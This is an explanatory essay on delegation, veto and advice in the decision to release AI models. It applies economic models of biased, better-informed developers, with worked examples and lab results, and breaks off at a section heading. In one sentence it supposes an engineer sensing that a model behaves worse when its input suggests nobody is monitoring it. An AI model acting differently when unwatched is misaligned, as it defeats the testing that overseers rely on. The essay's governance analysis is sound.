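# Delegation or veto: who should decide whether an AI model is released when the developer knows more

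## The release decision, the parties and their private information

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, for instance to find out whether a model can break into computer networks or ignores the limits its operators set. Someone must then decide whether to release the model to everyone, release it in restricted form, or withhold it. The company that ran the tests usually knows more than anyone else about the dangers, but it also earns the revenue from a release, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. Should such a company decide for itself, decide within limits, or need someone else's consent? Economists and political scientists have studied the general form of this question since the 1970s, mostly with reference to firms whose managers propose investments, legislatures that send bills to a president, and agencies that approve drugs.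 Very little of the theory deals with AI, so applying it to AI models usually means extending it beyond what its authors wrote.

In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision and gave safety as the reason. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Two months later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the "costly delays" involved. In both cases the developer held the evidence, bore the commercial cost of waiting and made the decision.

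A developer can release a model partially. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which relays a report by the news outlet Axios, says one option under consideration is to offer access through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications instead of a full public release. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) places the options on a scale from 0, where the developer keeps the model off the market, to 1, where every component is public and anyone may use it for any purpose. Some of the theory uses a similar scale, while other parts treat release as a yes-or-no choice, which keeps the algebra short but leaves out the options in between.

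The release decision involves three parties. The principal is whoever allocates the decision, such as a legislature acting for the public. The developer, which economists call the agent or the proposer, built the AI model, knows most about its risks and proposes its release. An outside party is a regulator, auditor or evaluator separate from both. Many of the formal models have only two players, with the principal holding the veto. But a legislature is unlikely to vote on each new AI model. It would give the veto to an outside party with its own preferences, and a result proved for two players may not hold when a third is added.

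The problem arises from bias, the amount by which a party's preferred decision differs from the principal's when both have the same facts. People disagree about how biased AI developers are. Business Today reports that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic fear their executives could put commercial interests ahead of safety, while Anthropic told Axios that it may hold back releases even at a commercial cost. The theory covers every level of bias, including none, so it applies whether or not the employees are right about any particular executive.

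### Four ways to allocate the decision

Under full delegation the developer decides and nobody can overrule it. Under delegation within limits the developer picks the option it prefers from those the principal permitted in advance. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study this second arrangement in *Optimal delegation*, where the permitted options form the delegation set. For an AI model the set might include access through a monitored online service and no release at all, but exclude publishing the weights, the numerical parameters with which anyone could run and alter the model. The arrangement requires commitment, meaning that the principal can fix a rule and keep to it even when it would benefit from breaking it.

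With a veto, the developer proposes a release, and the veto holder can accept or reject it but cannot impose a different one. If the veto holder rejects it, the status quo stands, which for a new model normally means no release. *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2016) describes the two-player version, in which a biased expert recommends an action and an uninformed decision maker either takes it or chooses an outside option.

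The fallback is also a design choice, and *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) lets the principal choose it in advance. As *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts, the US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. A regulator that must object by a deadline can lose its veto by being slow. *Certified Safe* proposes approval regulation for the most capable AI models. A firm could not legally sell such a model without a regulator's explicit approval, so a delay would keep the model off the market.

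Under advice, the developer reports or recommends and the principal decides. Economists call such advice cheap talk when it is free to give, unverifiable and non-binding. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) treats delegation as the alternative to this kind of communication. If the only options are release and no release, advice and a veto differ only when the developer opposes release. A principal who receives advice can then order the release anyway, but a veto holder has no proposal to accept. Advice and a veto differ more when there is a range of options, because a principal who receives advice can choose a more restricted release than the developer recommended, while a veto holder can only accept or reject the proposal.

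### Stopping, looking and choosing

People who call for "oversight" of AI releases often mean different powers. A veto is the power to stop something, an audit is the power to look at it, and authority is the power to choose. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei asked for both an audit and a veto. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he wanted evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access" who could assess safety practices independently. He also wanted a block on training or deploying models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. An evaluator with only this access can inform others but must rely on them to act.

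Conversely, a party that can block a release but cannot inspect the model may have little control over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent each put effort into learning the payoffs of a set of projects. A principal who has learned the payoffs picks the project it prefers. A principal who has learned nothing approves whatever the agent suggests, because any other choice would probably be worse, so the agent has real authority while the principal keeps formal authority. This happens more often when the principal is overloaded or rushed. Aghion and Tirole give the example of external members of a thesis jury who see only the finished thesis and can do little except accept it.

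Aghion and Tirole wrote about firms. The parallel for AI would be a regulator that may block any release but cannot run its own tests and sees each model a week before launch. But an uninformed regulator will approve whatever the developer proposes only if it expects the proposals to be good on average by its own standards. If it expects the typical release to do harm, it will refuse.

### Two kinds of private information

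The developer's first advantage is that it knows more facts about the model. According to *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), providers typically keep their choice of datasets, model architecture, weights and training procedure private. Trade-secret protection often prevents disclosure, so a regulator may have to rely on black-box access, querying the model without seeing inside it. Studying the products already on sale is of limited help because, according to Business Today, the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are far more capable than the public ones.

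How well the developer can convey what it knows depends on whether the other party can verify it. Aghion and Tirole call information hard if the other party can verify it at no cost once told, and soft if the other party can treat it only as a suggestion. A test that an outside laboratory can rerun produces nearly hard information. An engineer who has worked with a model for months may sense that it behaves worse when its input suggests that nobody is monitoring it. That information is soft, but it may be more important than the test result.

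A party can also keep its preferences private. A developer may not know how much evidence of safety a regulator will demand, and a legislature may not know whether the regulator it appoints will be timid or permissive. Economists call this private characteristic a type, and other parties know only its probability distribution. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020), the type is the veto player's ideal policy, a point on a line. The proposer knows how likely each point is, and everything else is common knowledge. For AI releases, the natural type is a cutoff, the weakest evidence of safety on which a party would still approve.

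The two kinds of asymmetric information should be kept separate because they give different reasons for granting discretion. A principal gives an expert discretion in order to use what the expert knows, and under fairly general conditions it gives more to an expert whose aims are closer to its own. The proposer in Kartik and colleagues' model offers a menu of options because it fears a rejection, not because it has anything to learn from the veto player about the merits of the policy. It therefore offers *less* choice when the veto player's aims are probably close to its own. Advice such as "trust the regulator more if it shares your goals" can thus be right in one setting and wrong in the other.

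A prior is the probability a party gives to something before seeing any evidence. An equilibrium is a combination of plans in which nobody could do better by changing only their own plan, and in which everyone's beliefs match how the others behave. One game can have several equilibria. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, point out that cheap talk always has an uninformative equilibrium. If the principal ignores every recommendation, the developer has no reason to make them informative, so the principal is right to ignore them. They set this equilibrium aside as not particularly natural, but the logic of the game doesn't rule it out, and a regulator and a developer who thoroughly distrust each other might well end up in it.

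### Why no money changes hands

Nearly all of this theory excludes payments that depend on the decision. Alonso and Matouschek assume the principal cannot commit to them, and *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) assumes they are infeasible. Aghion and Tirole in effect exclude them too, by assuming an agent so averse to income risk that it does not respond to bonuses. If such payments were possible, much of the problem could disappear. *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, lets the agent pay the principal for the right to decide. Delegation then becomes more attractive, because the agent can compensate the principal for losing control, and the parties choose the arrangement that gives them the most in total.

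That remedy suits a multinational and its subsidiary, the case Foerster and Habermacher discuss, but it is a poor fit for AI releases. A regulator that sold permission to release would look corrupt, and the fee would not reach the victims of a cyberattack unless somebody passed it on. Still, assuming away payments is a simplification, because fines and damages are payments made after release. *Certified Safe* notes that US developers already face some liability for negligence, and a developer that expects to pay for harm has less bias to begin with.

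### A worked example

Garfagnini and colleagues offer a game small enough to solve by hand. They had loan officers, division managers and journal referees in mind. Here the project is an AI model, with illustrative numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

The model is safe or unsafe, each with prior probability 1/2. For the principal, releasing a safe model is worth +1, releasing an unsafe one is worth −2, and not releasing is worth 0. Without further evidence, the expected value of release is ½·1 − ½·2 = −0.5, so the principal would withhold the model.

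The developer runs its tests and sees a signal s between 0 and 1. If the model is safe, s has the density 2s, so high values are common; if it is unsafe, the density is 2(1−s), and low values are common. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the chance that the model is safe given the signal is

½·2s / [½·2s + ½·2(1−s)] = s.

The signal s can thus be read as the probability that the model is safe. A principal who saw it would value a release at s·1 − (1−s)·2 = 3s − 2, which is negative when s is below 2/3 and positive when s is above it. For example, the value is −0.2 at s = 0.6 and +0.1 at s = 0.7.

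It helps to have the value of every possible cutoff as well, since a biased developer will use a different one. Suppose the model goes out whenever s is at least t. A safe model then passes with probability 1 − t², the area under 2s from t to 1, and an unsafe model passes with probability (1−t)². The principal's expected value is

V(t) = ½·1·(1−t²) − ½·2·(1−t)² = ½(1−t²) − (1−t)².

The slope of this function is 2 − 3t, which is zero at t = 2/3, as before. At that point, V = 5/18 − 1/9 = 1/6, or about 0.167.

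| Cutoff t | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | V(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always release) | 100% | 100% | −0.5 |
| 1/3 | 89% | 44% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 25% | 0.125 |
| 2/3 | 56% | 11% | 0.167 |
| 5/6 | 31% | 3% | 0.125 |
| 1 (never release) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The full-information benchmark of 0.167 is what the principal would get if it saw the developer's evidence and decided for itself. This is well below the 0.5 it would get if it knew for certain which models were safe, because the tests are noisy. Even the best rule releases one in nine unsafe models and holds back four in nine safe ones. Garfagnini and colleagues call these errors false acceptance and false rejection. Only better tests would remove them, regardless of who has the authority to decide.

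The principal's best cutoff depends heavily on the loss from an unsafe release. With a prior of 1/2 and a gain of 1 from a safe release, a loss of R puts the cutoff at R/(1+R). If the loss were 20 instead of 2, the principal would require a signal of at least about 0.95, up from 0.67.

The developer's bias is an extra gain b from releasing a safe model, so a safe release is worth 1 + b to the developer and an unsafe one is worth −2. Any b above zero makes the developer willing to release at a probability of safety below 2/3. The developer still cares about safety, because it bears the full loss from an unsafe release. A real company may not bear all of the harm, but the example covers that case too. A developer that gained 1 from a safe release and bore only half the loss from an unsafe one would make the same decisions as a developer with b = 1. An infinite b describes a developer that wants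 release whatever the tests show.

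## Delegation: letting the developer decide, with or without limits

Delegation leaves the release decision to the developer, which has the best information. The developer acts on everything its tests have shown, but because it is biased, it will release some models that the principal would have withheld after seeing the same results. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on what the principal could do instead. Its main alternative is to keep the decision and ask the developer for advice, which a biased developer has reason to slant.

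The economist Bengt Holmström gave the problem its modern form around 1980. An agent observes a state, meaning the facts that determine which action is best. The principal doesn't observe the state but can commit to a rule in advance. Suppose the principal promises a particular decision for each report the agent could send. The agent will send whichever report leads to the decision it likes best, so the principal does just as well by publishing the list of possible decisions and letting the agent choose. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, credit Holmström with showing that a principal that can fully commit does best by restricting the set of decisions and delegating the choice within it, which leaves the problem of finding the best set.

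One case is simple enough to solve by hand, and much of the later literature uses it. The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The principal wants the action a to equal θ and suffers a loss of (a − θ)², the squared error. The developer wants θ + b, so its loss is (a − θ − b)². Carried over to AI, θ could stand for the amount of public access to a model that would be best given the facts, and b for the additional access the developer wants for commercial reasons. The value 1 marks the widest access the principal could ever favour, and the developer may want to go beyond it. (Here b is a distance on the scale of actions. In the release example it was an extra payoff, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.)

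Under full delegation, the developer picks θ + b, and the principal loses b² whatever the state. With a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.010. A principal that decides without any information picks the midpoint, 1/2, and its expected loss is the variance of the state, 1/12 or about 0.083. If b is greater than √(1/12), about 0.289, the principal does better by choosing the midpoint than by delegating.

### How much advice can convey

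Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what a biased expert can credibly tell someone who keeps the decision. Exact reports don't work. If the principal believed them, the developer would add b to every number it reported, and the principal would soon stop believing them. Vaguer reports can survive. In every equilibrium of their model the expert divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist. They supplied a correct one, and the theorem stands.)

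With a bias of 0.1, the most informative division has two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1. The principal picks the middle of the interval the developer reports, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer that observes exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between them. It prefers the response to "low" below 0.3 and the response to "high" above 0.3. Neither side gains by deviating, and the principal's expected loss is 0.031, which is much lower than the loss from guessing but about three times the loss from full delegation.

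More intervals would mean better information, but the bias limits how many are possible. A division into N intervals requires 2N(N−1)b to be less than 1, so three intervals need a bias below 1/12, and once the bias reaches 1/4 the developer can convey nothing. The principal's expected loss with N intervals is

1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The first term is what the principal would lose if the intervals were equally long. The second arises because each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b, so advice becomes vaguer as the developer asks for more. With two or more intervals, the second term is at least b². The principal loses exactly b² under full delegation, so in this case full delegation is better than any form of informative advice.

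Dessein proved a more general version in 2002. A principal prefers delegating to communicating as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to its uncertainty about the environment. The advantage is biggest for small biases. As the bias b shrinks, the loss from the best available advice falls roughly in line with b/3, while the loss from delegation falls much faster, with b². At a bias of 0.01, the loss is 0.0033 with advice and 0.0001 with delegation. This is because even slight suspicion makes advice much less informative, whereas a slightly biased developer who is free to decide makes only slightly wrong decisions. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme, and that delegating to an intermediary sometimes raises it.

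The theorem assumes that the developer sees the whole state, that the principal has no evidence of its own, and that the principal knows the size and direction of the bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that the comparison can go either way when any of these assumptions fails. For AI, the first is doubtful. A developer may know what its model does in tests but have little idea how criminals would use it or how well hospitals and power companies could defend themselves.

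A middle course requires less commitment than delegation. In Kolotilin and colleagues' model, the principal can rule out certain decisions in advance but cannot promise to follow the developer's recommendation among those that remain. Universities do something similar with tenure, where the only choices after a fixed period are promotion and departure. With fewer options left, the principal has less room to correct for the developer's exaggeration, so the developer exaggerates less. At a bias of 0.25, where ordinary advice conveys nothing, the principal loses 0.063 under full delegation but about 0.048 if it keeps only the options 0.3125 and 0.6875. It then learns from the recommendation whether the state is above 0.25, and following the recommendation is in its own interest. A legislature that could not bind a regulator to accept a developer's choice might still be able to fix a short list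 of release categories by law.

### Capping the developer's choice

A principal that can commit has better options than a completely free hand. A developer with an upward bias never asks for too little, so a minimum would serve no purpose. A maximum might. Suppose the principal permits any action up to a cap c. The developer takes θ + b when that is permitted and c when it isn't, and the expected loss is

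b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The slope of this expression with respect to c is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero at c = 1 − b. With a bias of 0.1, the best cap is 0.9, and it binds whenever the state is above 0.8. The states between 0.8 and 1 average 0.9, so the cap is also what the principal would choose if it knew only that the cap was binding. The same property identifies the best cap more generally. The expected loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0087 at a bias of 0.1.

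| Bias b | Best cheap talk | Full delegation | Delegation with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

The cap adds little when the bias is small and a lot when it is large. At a bias of 0.3, letting the developer decide without limits is worse than guessing, but capping its choice at 0.7 is still much better than guessing. The benefit disappears only at a bias of 0.5, because the developer would then choose the cap in every state.

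For AI releases, a ban on publishing the weights would be a cap of this kind, and it would apply whatever the developer reports about a particular model. The cap will sometimes be too strict. With a bias of 0.1 and a state of 0.97, for example, the principal would want more than the 0.9 the cap allows. The principal accepts this error because it cannot tell such a case from one where the developer merely claims that 0.97 is right.

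The permitted set here is an interval with no gaps. If the principal removes a narrow band from the middle, developers who would have chosen an action in the band move to its lower or upper edge. The downward moves help the principal, because the developer's choices are too high, and the upward moves hurt. If all states are equally likely, these two effects cancel, but the actions become more scattered, which is a loss for the principal. A gap can help the principal only if the states that lead to a downward move are much more common than those that lead to an upward one. With a constant bias b, the probability density must fall by a factor of about 2.7 over every distance b on the scale, which would be a very steep decline at a bias of 0.1.

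He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, trace later work on when an interval is optimal. With squared losses, a constant bias and a suitably regular distribution of states, it is optimal even if the principal may also use lotteries. Gaps in the permitted set become useful when the agent's preferred action responds less to the facts than the principal's does. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano studied this case in 1991, as did Alonso and Matouschek in 2008. If the middle is unavailable, an agent that always wants something close to it will at least move in the right direction. In 2013, Manuel Amador and Kyle Bagwell extended the conditions for intervals to a wider class of preferences, with caps on import tariffs as their main application. Gaps can also help when the agent must first make an effort to learn the state, because an acceptable middle option would let it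 avoid that effort.

An AI developer may be biased in either of two ways. It may want somewhat more access than the principal does in every case, which calls for a cap. Or it may have settled on a launch plan months earlier and adjust it too little in response to test results. The second kind of developer would choose a cautious-looking partial release for nearly every model, including those that should stay inside the company. Removing that option might force it to base its decision on the test results, but could also push it towards full release. The principal would therefore need to know which way the developer leans when it must choose between releasing a model fully and keeping it internal.

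### Closer preferences, more discretion

The best cap, 1 − b, rises as the bias b falls. A developer with a bias of 0.3 may go up to 0.7, one with a bias of 0.1 may go up to 0.9, and one with no bias may do as it likes. Political scientists call this the ally principle: an agent should get more discretion the closer its preferences are to the principal's.

The principle covers only the discretion an expert gets because of its knowledge, so it does not apply to the menus in Kartik and colleagues' model. It also does not settle the choice between delegation and advice, because a developer whose preferences are closer to the principal's makes better decisions but also gives more honest advice. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's model, the number of options a principal should permit rises steadily with alignment, but the case for delegating rather than asking for advice does not.

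Discretion should also depend on how much the principal already knows. Suppose the principal can narrow the best level of access to a range of width w, with every value in the range equally likely. Full discretion then beats a fixed decision only if the developer's bias is below w/√12. A developer with a bias of 0.1 meets this condition for an entirely new kind of model, where w is 1, but not for a minor update where w is 0.3, since the limit is then about 0.087. The same developer should have less freedom over the update because it has less private information about the best level of access.

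### Full delegation in the release example

In the previous section's release example, the developer gains 1 + b from releasing a safe model and loses 2 from releasing an unsafe one. It releases whenever s(1 + b) is at least 2(1 − s), so its cutoff is 2/(3 + b), while the principal's is 2/3.

When the developer has a bias of 1, its cutoff is 1/2 and delegation gives the principal a value of 0.125. This is three quarters of the full-information value of 0.167. With a bias of 3, the cutoff falls to 1/3 and the value falls to zero. The developer still learns a lot from its tests, but it releases so many unsafe models that the principal would do equally well by banning release. With a bias of 5, the cutoff is 1/4 and the value is −0.094, so the principal would do better with a ban.

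Advice does no better than delegation here unless the bias exceeds 3. Garfagnini and colleagues show that when the only choices are acceptance and rejection, informative advice leads to exactly the same decisions as delegation. Their result differs from Dessein's because he allows a continuous range of choices, where the principal would discount the advice and the developer would respond by exaggerating. A principal that can only accept or reject has no way to discount advice partially. It follows a recommendation to release if such recommendations are good on average, so the developer can recommend release exactly when it wants release. Above a bias of 3, the principal ignores the recommendation and withholds the model, which gives it a payoff of zero instead of a loss. Keeping the decision therefore protects the principal from a very biased developer and leaves it no worse off if the developer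 is only moderately biased.

With two options there is also little scope for limits, since the principal can only permit release or forbid it. Adding a third option, restricted release, gives the principal more scope. Suppose a restricted release brings the principal and the developer each half the benefit of a full release if the model is safe, and a quarter of the harm if it is unsafe. The principal's payoffs from it are then +0.5 and −0.5. The table gives the principal's expected value for three delegation sets, all of which let the developer withhold the model.

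| Developer's bias | Full release permitted | Only restricted release permitted | Both permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.111 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.080 | 0.039 |
| 5 | −0.094 | 0.061 | −0.050 |

The moderately biased developer should have both options, because it uses restricted release for the doubtful cases and full release for the promising ones. The other two developers should have only the restricted option. A developer with a bias of 5 will use it for any model with at least a one-in-seven chance of being safe, but the reduced harm makes even that worthwhile. The principal in this example can benefit from a developer it would never trust with a full release. How far this holds for real models depends on whether restrictions reduce the harm by more than they reduce the benefit, and on whether the developer can keep a restricted model from leaking.

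### Delegating without knowing which states are likely

The calculations above assume that the principal knows how probable each state is. A legislature writing rules for AI models that do not exist yet has little basis for estimating those probabilities. In 2026, two teams of economists independently dropped the assumption. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) mentions a firm entering a new market and a policymaker facing a novel regulatory problem, though neither team discusses AI. The teams have since merged their work in He and colleagues' paper.

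The principal in this model knows that the state lies between 0 and 1, that both parties' losses are squared errors, and how large the developer's bias is. It does not know the distribution of states, so it judges each rule by the expected loss in the state where the rule does worst. The same rule remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper bound on the bias.

If the principal must announce a fixed set of options, it minimizes its worst-case loss by delegating fully when the bias b is at most 1/2 and fixing the action at 1/2 when the bias is larger. The worst-case loss is b² in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Adding a cap does not reduce the worst-case loss. With a bias of 0.1, for example, a cap of 0.9 reduces the average loss, but the developer still overshoots by the full 0.1 in any state below 0.8. More generally, any fixed set that lets the developer respond to its information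 contains an action that is exactly what the developer wants in some state, and in that state the principal suffers the whole bias.

The principal can improve on this by drawing the set of permitted actions at random. In an example from He and colleagues with a bias of 1/2, the best fixed rule has a worst-case loss of 0.25. The principal instead imposes the action 1/4 with probability 1/3, and lets the developer choose anything from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. The imposed action works well in low states and badly in high ones, while discretion does the reverse. The average loss over the draw is therefore at most 3/16, or about 0.188, in any state.

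The optimal rule refines the same idea. Every draw includes a default action. Every draw also excludes a range of actions just above the default, and most of the developer's discretion comes from an interval beyond that gap, whose floor and ceiling are random. Sometimes there is no interval and the default is the only option. The default is

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)),

and the worst-case loss is its square. At a bias of 1/2 the default is about 0.41, no draw permits anything between 0.41 and 0.59, and the worst-case loss falls to about 0.166.

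The gap keeps the developer at the default when the state is low. Even in the lowest state the developer wants more than the default, so it would always take a slightly higher action if one were available. With the gap, it leaves the default only if it wants a considerably higher action. Randomness discourages the developer from exaggerating the state. Suppose the principal wants the average action to rise with the state but stay below what the developer would choose. The developer then gains by claiming that the state is higher than it is, unless higher claims also bring something it dislikes. The models exclude payments, so the principal can't charge for higher claims, but it can attach more risk to them, since with squared losses both parties dislike variance. A higher claim then brings a higher but riskier average action, and a developer with a weak case finds the extra risk not worth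 taking.

He and colleagues also describe a two-step version that looks more like an approval procedure. The principal draws and announces the lowest action available above the default. The developer then decides whether to stay at the default or apply for more. If it applies, a lottery determines whether it can choose from a range of actions or must return to the default. For an AI model, the default might be access for a small group of vetted customers. A developer could apply for a much broader release, but not for a slightly wider one.

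The gain from randomising depends heavily on the developer's bias. At a bias of 0.5, the randomised rule cuts the worst-case loss by a third. At 0.3 the cut is about 9 per cent, from 0.090 to 0.081, and at 0.1 it is roughly a hundredth of one per cent. A principal who has no prior and faces a fairly well-aligned developer might as well delegate fully. The randomised rule is also hard to imagine in public administration. A regulator that sent a model back to restricted access because of a random draw would have to defend that decision to the developer, probably in court. It would also be tempted to draw again whenever it disliked the result, and the rule only works if the developer is sure that it won't.

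The result also depends on what the principal knows. He and colleagues note that in related models where the principal knows the average state, intervals or lotteries over intervals become optimal again. That assumption may be more realistic for AI regulators, who have seen several generations of AI models and have some idea of what a typical one is like.

McGovern and colleagues allow the bias to change with the state. If the bias is small in low states and grows as the state rises, the principal may let the agent choose in low states. It then uses a different lottery for each report in the middle of the range and a single lottery for all the highest reports. McGovern and colleagues also consider an agent that responds too little to the facts, like the developer with the fixed launch plan. With such an agent, the principal randomises even in the state where both parties want the same action.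 This makes the middle of the range less attractive to an agent that should be choosing a more extreme action.

McGovern and colleagues also ask whether a principal should link several delegated decisions, for instance by capping the number of wide releases a developer can make each year. Such quotas help in some other models, because a developer that exaggerates about one product uses up its allowance for the next. They find that quotas add nothing when the principal knows the agent's preferences, those preferences have a similar form across decisions, and the principal knows nothing about how the states are distributed or related. In the worst case all the states move together, so that every model deserves wide access or none does, and the quota is the same in both situations.

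### Delegation in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people delegate less than the theory recommends. In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) had uninformed principals choose between delegating fully to an informed agent and keeping the decision while receiving a free, unverifiable message. In one of two games, delegation was worse for both players than communication, even if the message was meaningless. Principals almost always kept their authority, and agents told the truth. In the other game, theory predicted that messages would carry no information, so both players would gain from delegation. Principals chose delegation significantly more often than communication, but a non-negligible fraction kept control, and some agents sent informative messages anyway.

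Lai and Lim explain principals' reluctance to delegate with level-k reasoning, a model in which players think only a limited number of steps ahead and expect others to think fewer. A principal that expects its agent to be less than fully strategic also expects some honest information, so it makes sense to keep control. The agents' behaviour was consistent with that belief, so the principals who kept control were not simply attached to power.

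Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a larger experiment at the University of Amsterdam, with 466 subjects, in which principals could also restrict the agent's choice. There were three projects and four states. In three of the states, both players preferred the same project. In the fourth, the principal's favourite paid 120 points to the principal and 10 to the agent, the agent's favourite paid the reverse, and a compromise paid 80 to each. The experimenters set the chance of this conflict state at 25, 40 or 60 per cent. According to the theory, a delegating principal should permit three projects when the chance is 25 per cent, two when it is 40 and one when it is 60.

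When the experimenters made them delegate, the principals permitted 2.6, 1.9 and 1.7 projects on average. That supports the ally principle, but less strongly at the lower end. Principals facing a 60 per cent chance of conflict gave more freedom than they should have, and the difference between 1.9 and 1.7 was not statistically significant on its own. The 25 and 60 per cent treatments also came from separate rounds of the experiment with somewhat different rules for messages, which makes the three averages harder to compare.

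When principals could choose between delegation and advice, they delegated in 37, 35 and 29 per cent of cases at the three levels of conflict, with no significant trend. Some of them clearly valued the power to set limits. In later periods of the second round, principals could delegate only without limits, and delegation fell to 15 per cent of cases at a 40 per cent chance of conflict and 6 per cent at a 60 per cent chance. Keeping control was not an obvious mistake, because in the earlier parts, where the experimenters imposed each arrangement in turn, advice earned principals significantly more than delegation at the middle level of conflict, with no significant difference at the other two.

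Advice did well because agents were mostly truthful when interests coincided. In the conflict state, they admitted the conflict or declined to comment in only 2, 7 and 12 per cent of cases, and otherwise sent a misleading message. A principal judging a developer by its record could therefore easily be misled, since years of accurate reports about harmless models are little evidence of what the developer would report if a profitable model turned out to be dangerous. The subjects had less reason to be honest than an AI company might, because the experimenters paired them with a new partner at random each period, while a company that deals with the same regulator for years has a reputation to lose.

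## The veto: approving or rejecting what the developer proposes

A principal that does not want to let the developer decide alone can keep a veto over its proposals. In the models below, everyone knows what the veto holder wants, and the veto holder's only evidence about the AI model is what it can infer from the proposal. The veto holder is usually the principal itself. The applications to AI go beyond the original papers.

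In the basic model, from Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal in 1978, a proposer and a veto holder both know all the facts. Kartik and colleagues set out its solution on a line where the status quo is 0, the proposer's favourite option is 1, and the veto holder's favourite is v. If v is above 0, the veto holder accepts any option at least as close to v as the status quo, so anything from 0 to 2v. The proposer therefore offers 2v if v is between 0 and 1/2, and its own favourite if v is higher. If v is zero or less, the veto holder would reject any increase, and the status quo stays.

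For AI, the line could represent the scale of public access, with 0 meaning no release. A regulator whose ideal is 0.4 would end up with 0.8, which it likes no better than no release. If access of 0.3 were already in place, the same regulator would accept nothing above 0.5. The worse the status quo is for the veto holder, the more the proposer can demand. In this model, the veto holder never rejects anything because the proposer only makes proposals that will pass. So if a regulator has never blocked a release, we can't tell from that alone whether it is very influential or nearly powerless.

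### How a veto distorts proposals

The analysis changes when only the developer knows the facts. Dessein finds that a veto then usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. This is easiest to follow in the previous section's example, where all states are equally likely, the principal wants an action of θ and the developer wants θ + b. Let the bias b be 0.1 and the status quo 0.4.

Under full delegation the developer picks θ + 0.1 and the principal loses 0.0100. This choice reveals the state, so a proposal of 0.5 shows that the state is 0.4. The argument rests on the assumption that a veto holder will act on what it has learned, because it cannot commit to do otherwise. It would reject 0.5, since the status quo is exactly what it wants in that state. It would also reject the developer's honest request for θ + 0.1 in every other state between 0.3 and 0.5. The developer foresees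 these rejections and asks for something else.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer prove that the equilibrium Dessein used conveys more information than any other equilibrium of this game. It differs from full delegation in the following states.

| State | Action under delegation | Action with a veto | Change in the principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.0007 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.0007 |
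| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.0013 |

In states between 0.4 and 0.6, the developer asks for 0.6. The veto holder cannot tell these states apart, and their average, 0.5, is as far from 0.6 as from 0.4, so the veto holder is just willing to approve. The exaggeration then spreads to higher states. If a developer in a state slightly above 0.6 could get the 0.7 it wants by asking for it, developers in slightly lower states would also ask for 0.7, so the developer in the higher state has to ask for 0.8.

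The veto helps the principal only in states just below the status quo. An equal loss in the next band up cancels that gain, and the highest band adds further losses. On average the action still exceeds the principal's ideal by 0.1, as it does under delegation, but it follows the facts less closely. The principal's total loss is b² + 4b³/3, or 0.0113. If the status quo is no release, at the bottom of the scale, the loss is b² + 2b³/3, or 0.0107, which is closer to the loss under delegation but still larger.

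Mylovanov restates Dessein's condition for this case. Delegation is better if the bias is at most a third of the distance from the status quo to the top of the scale. When the status quo is 0.4, that limit is 0.2. With a larger bias, a veto is better if the principal is not too averse to risk.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer apply the model to a doctor who earns more by treating more and a patient who may refuse treatment. The doctor distorts the diagnosis to avoid a refusal, and the patient can lose more from the poor information than from overtreatment.

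### When a veto deters bad projects

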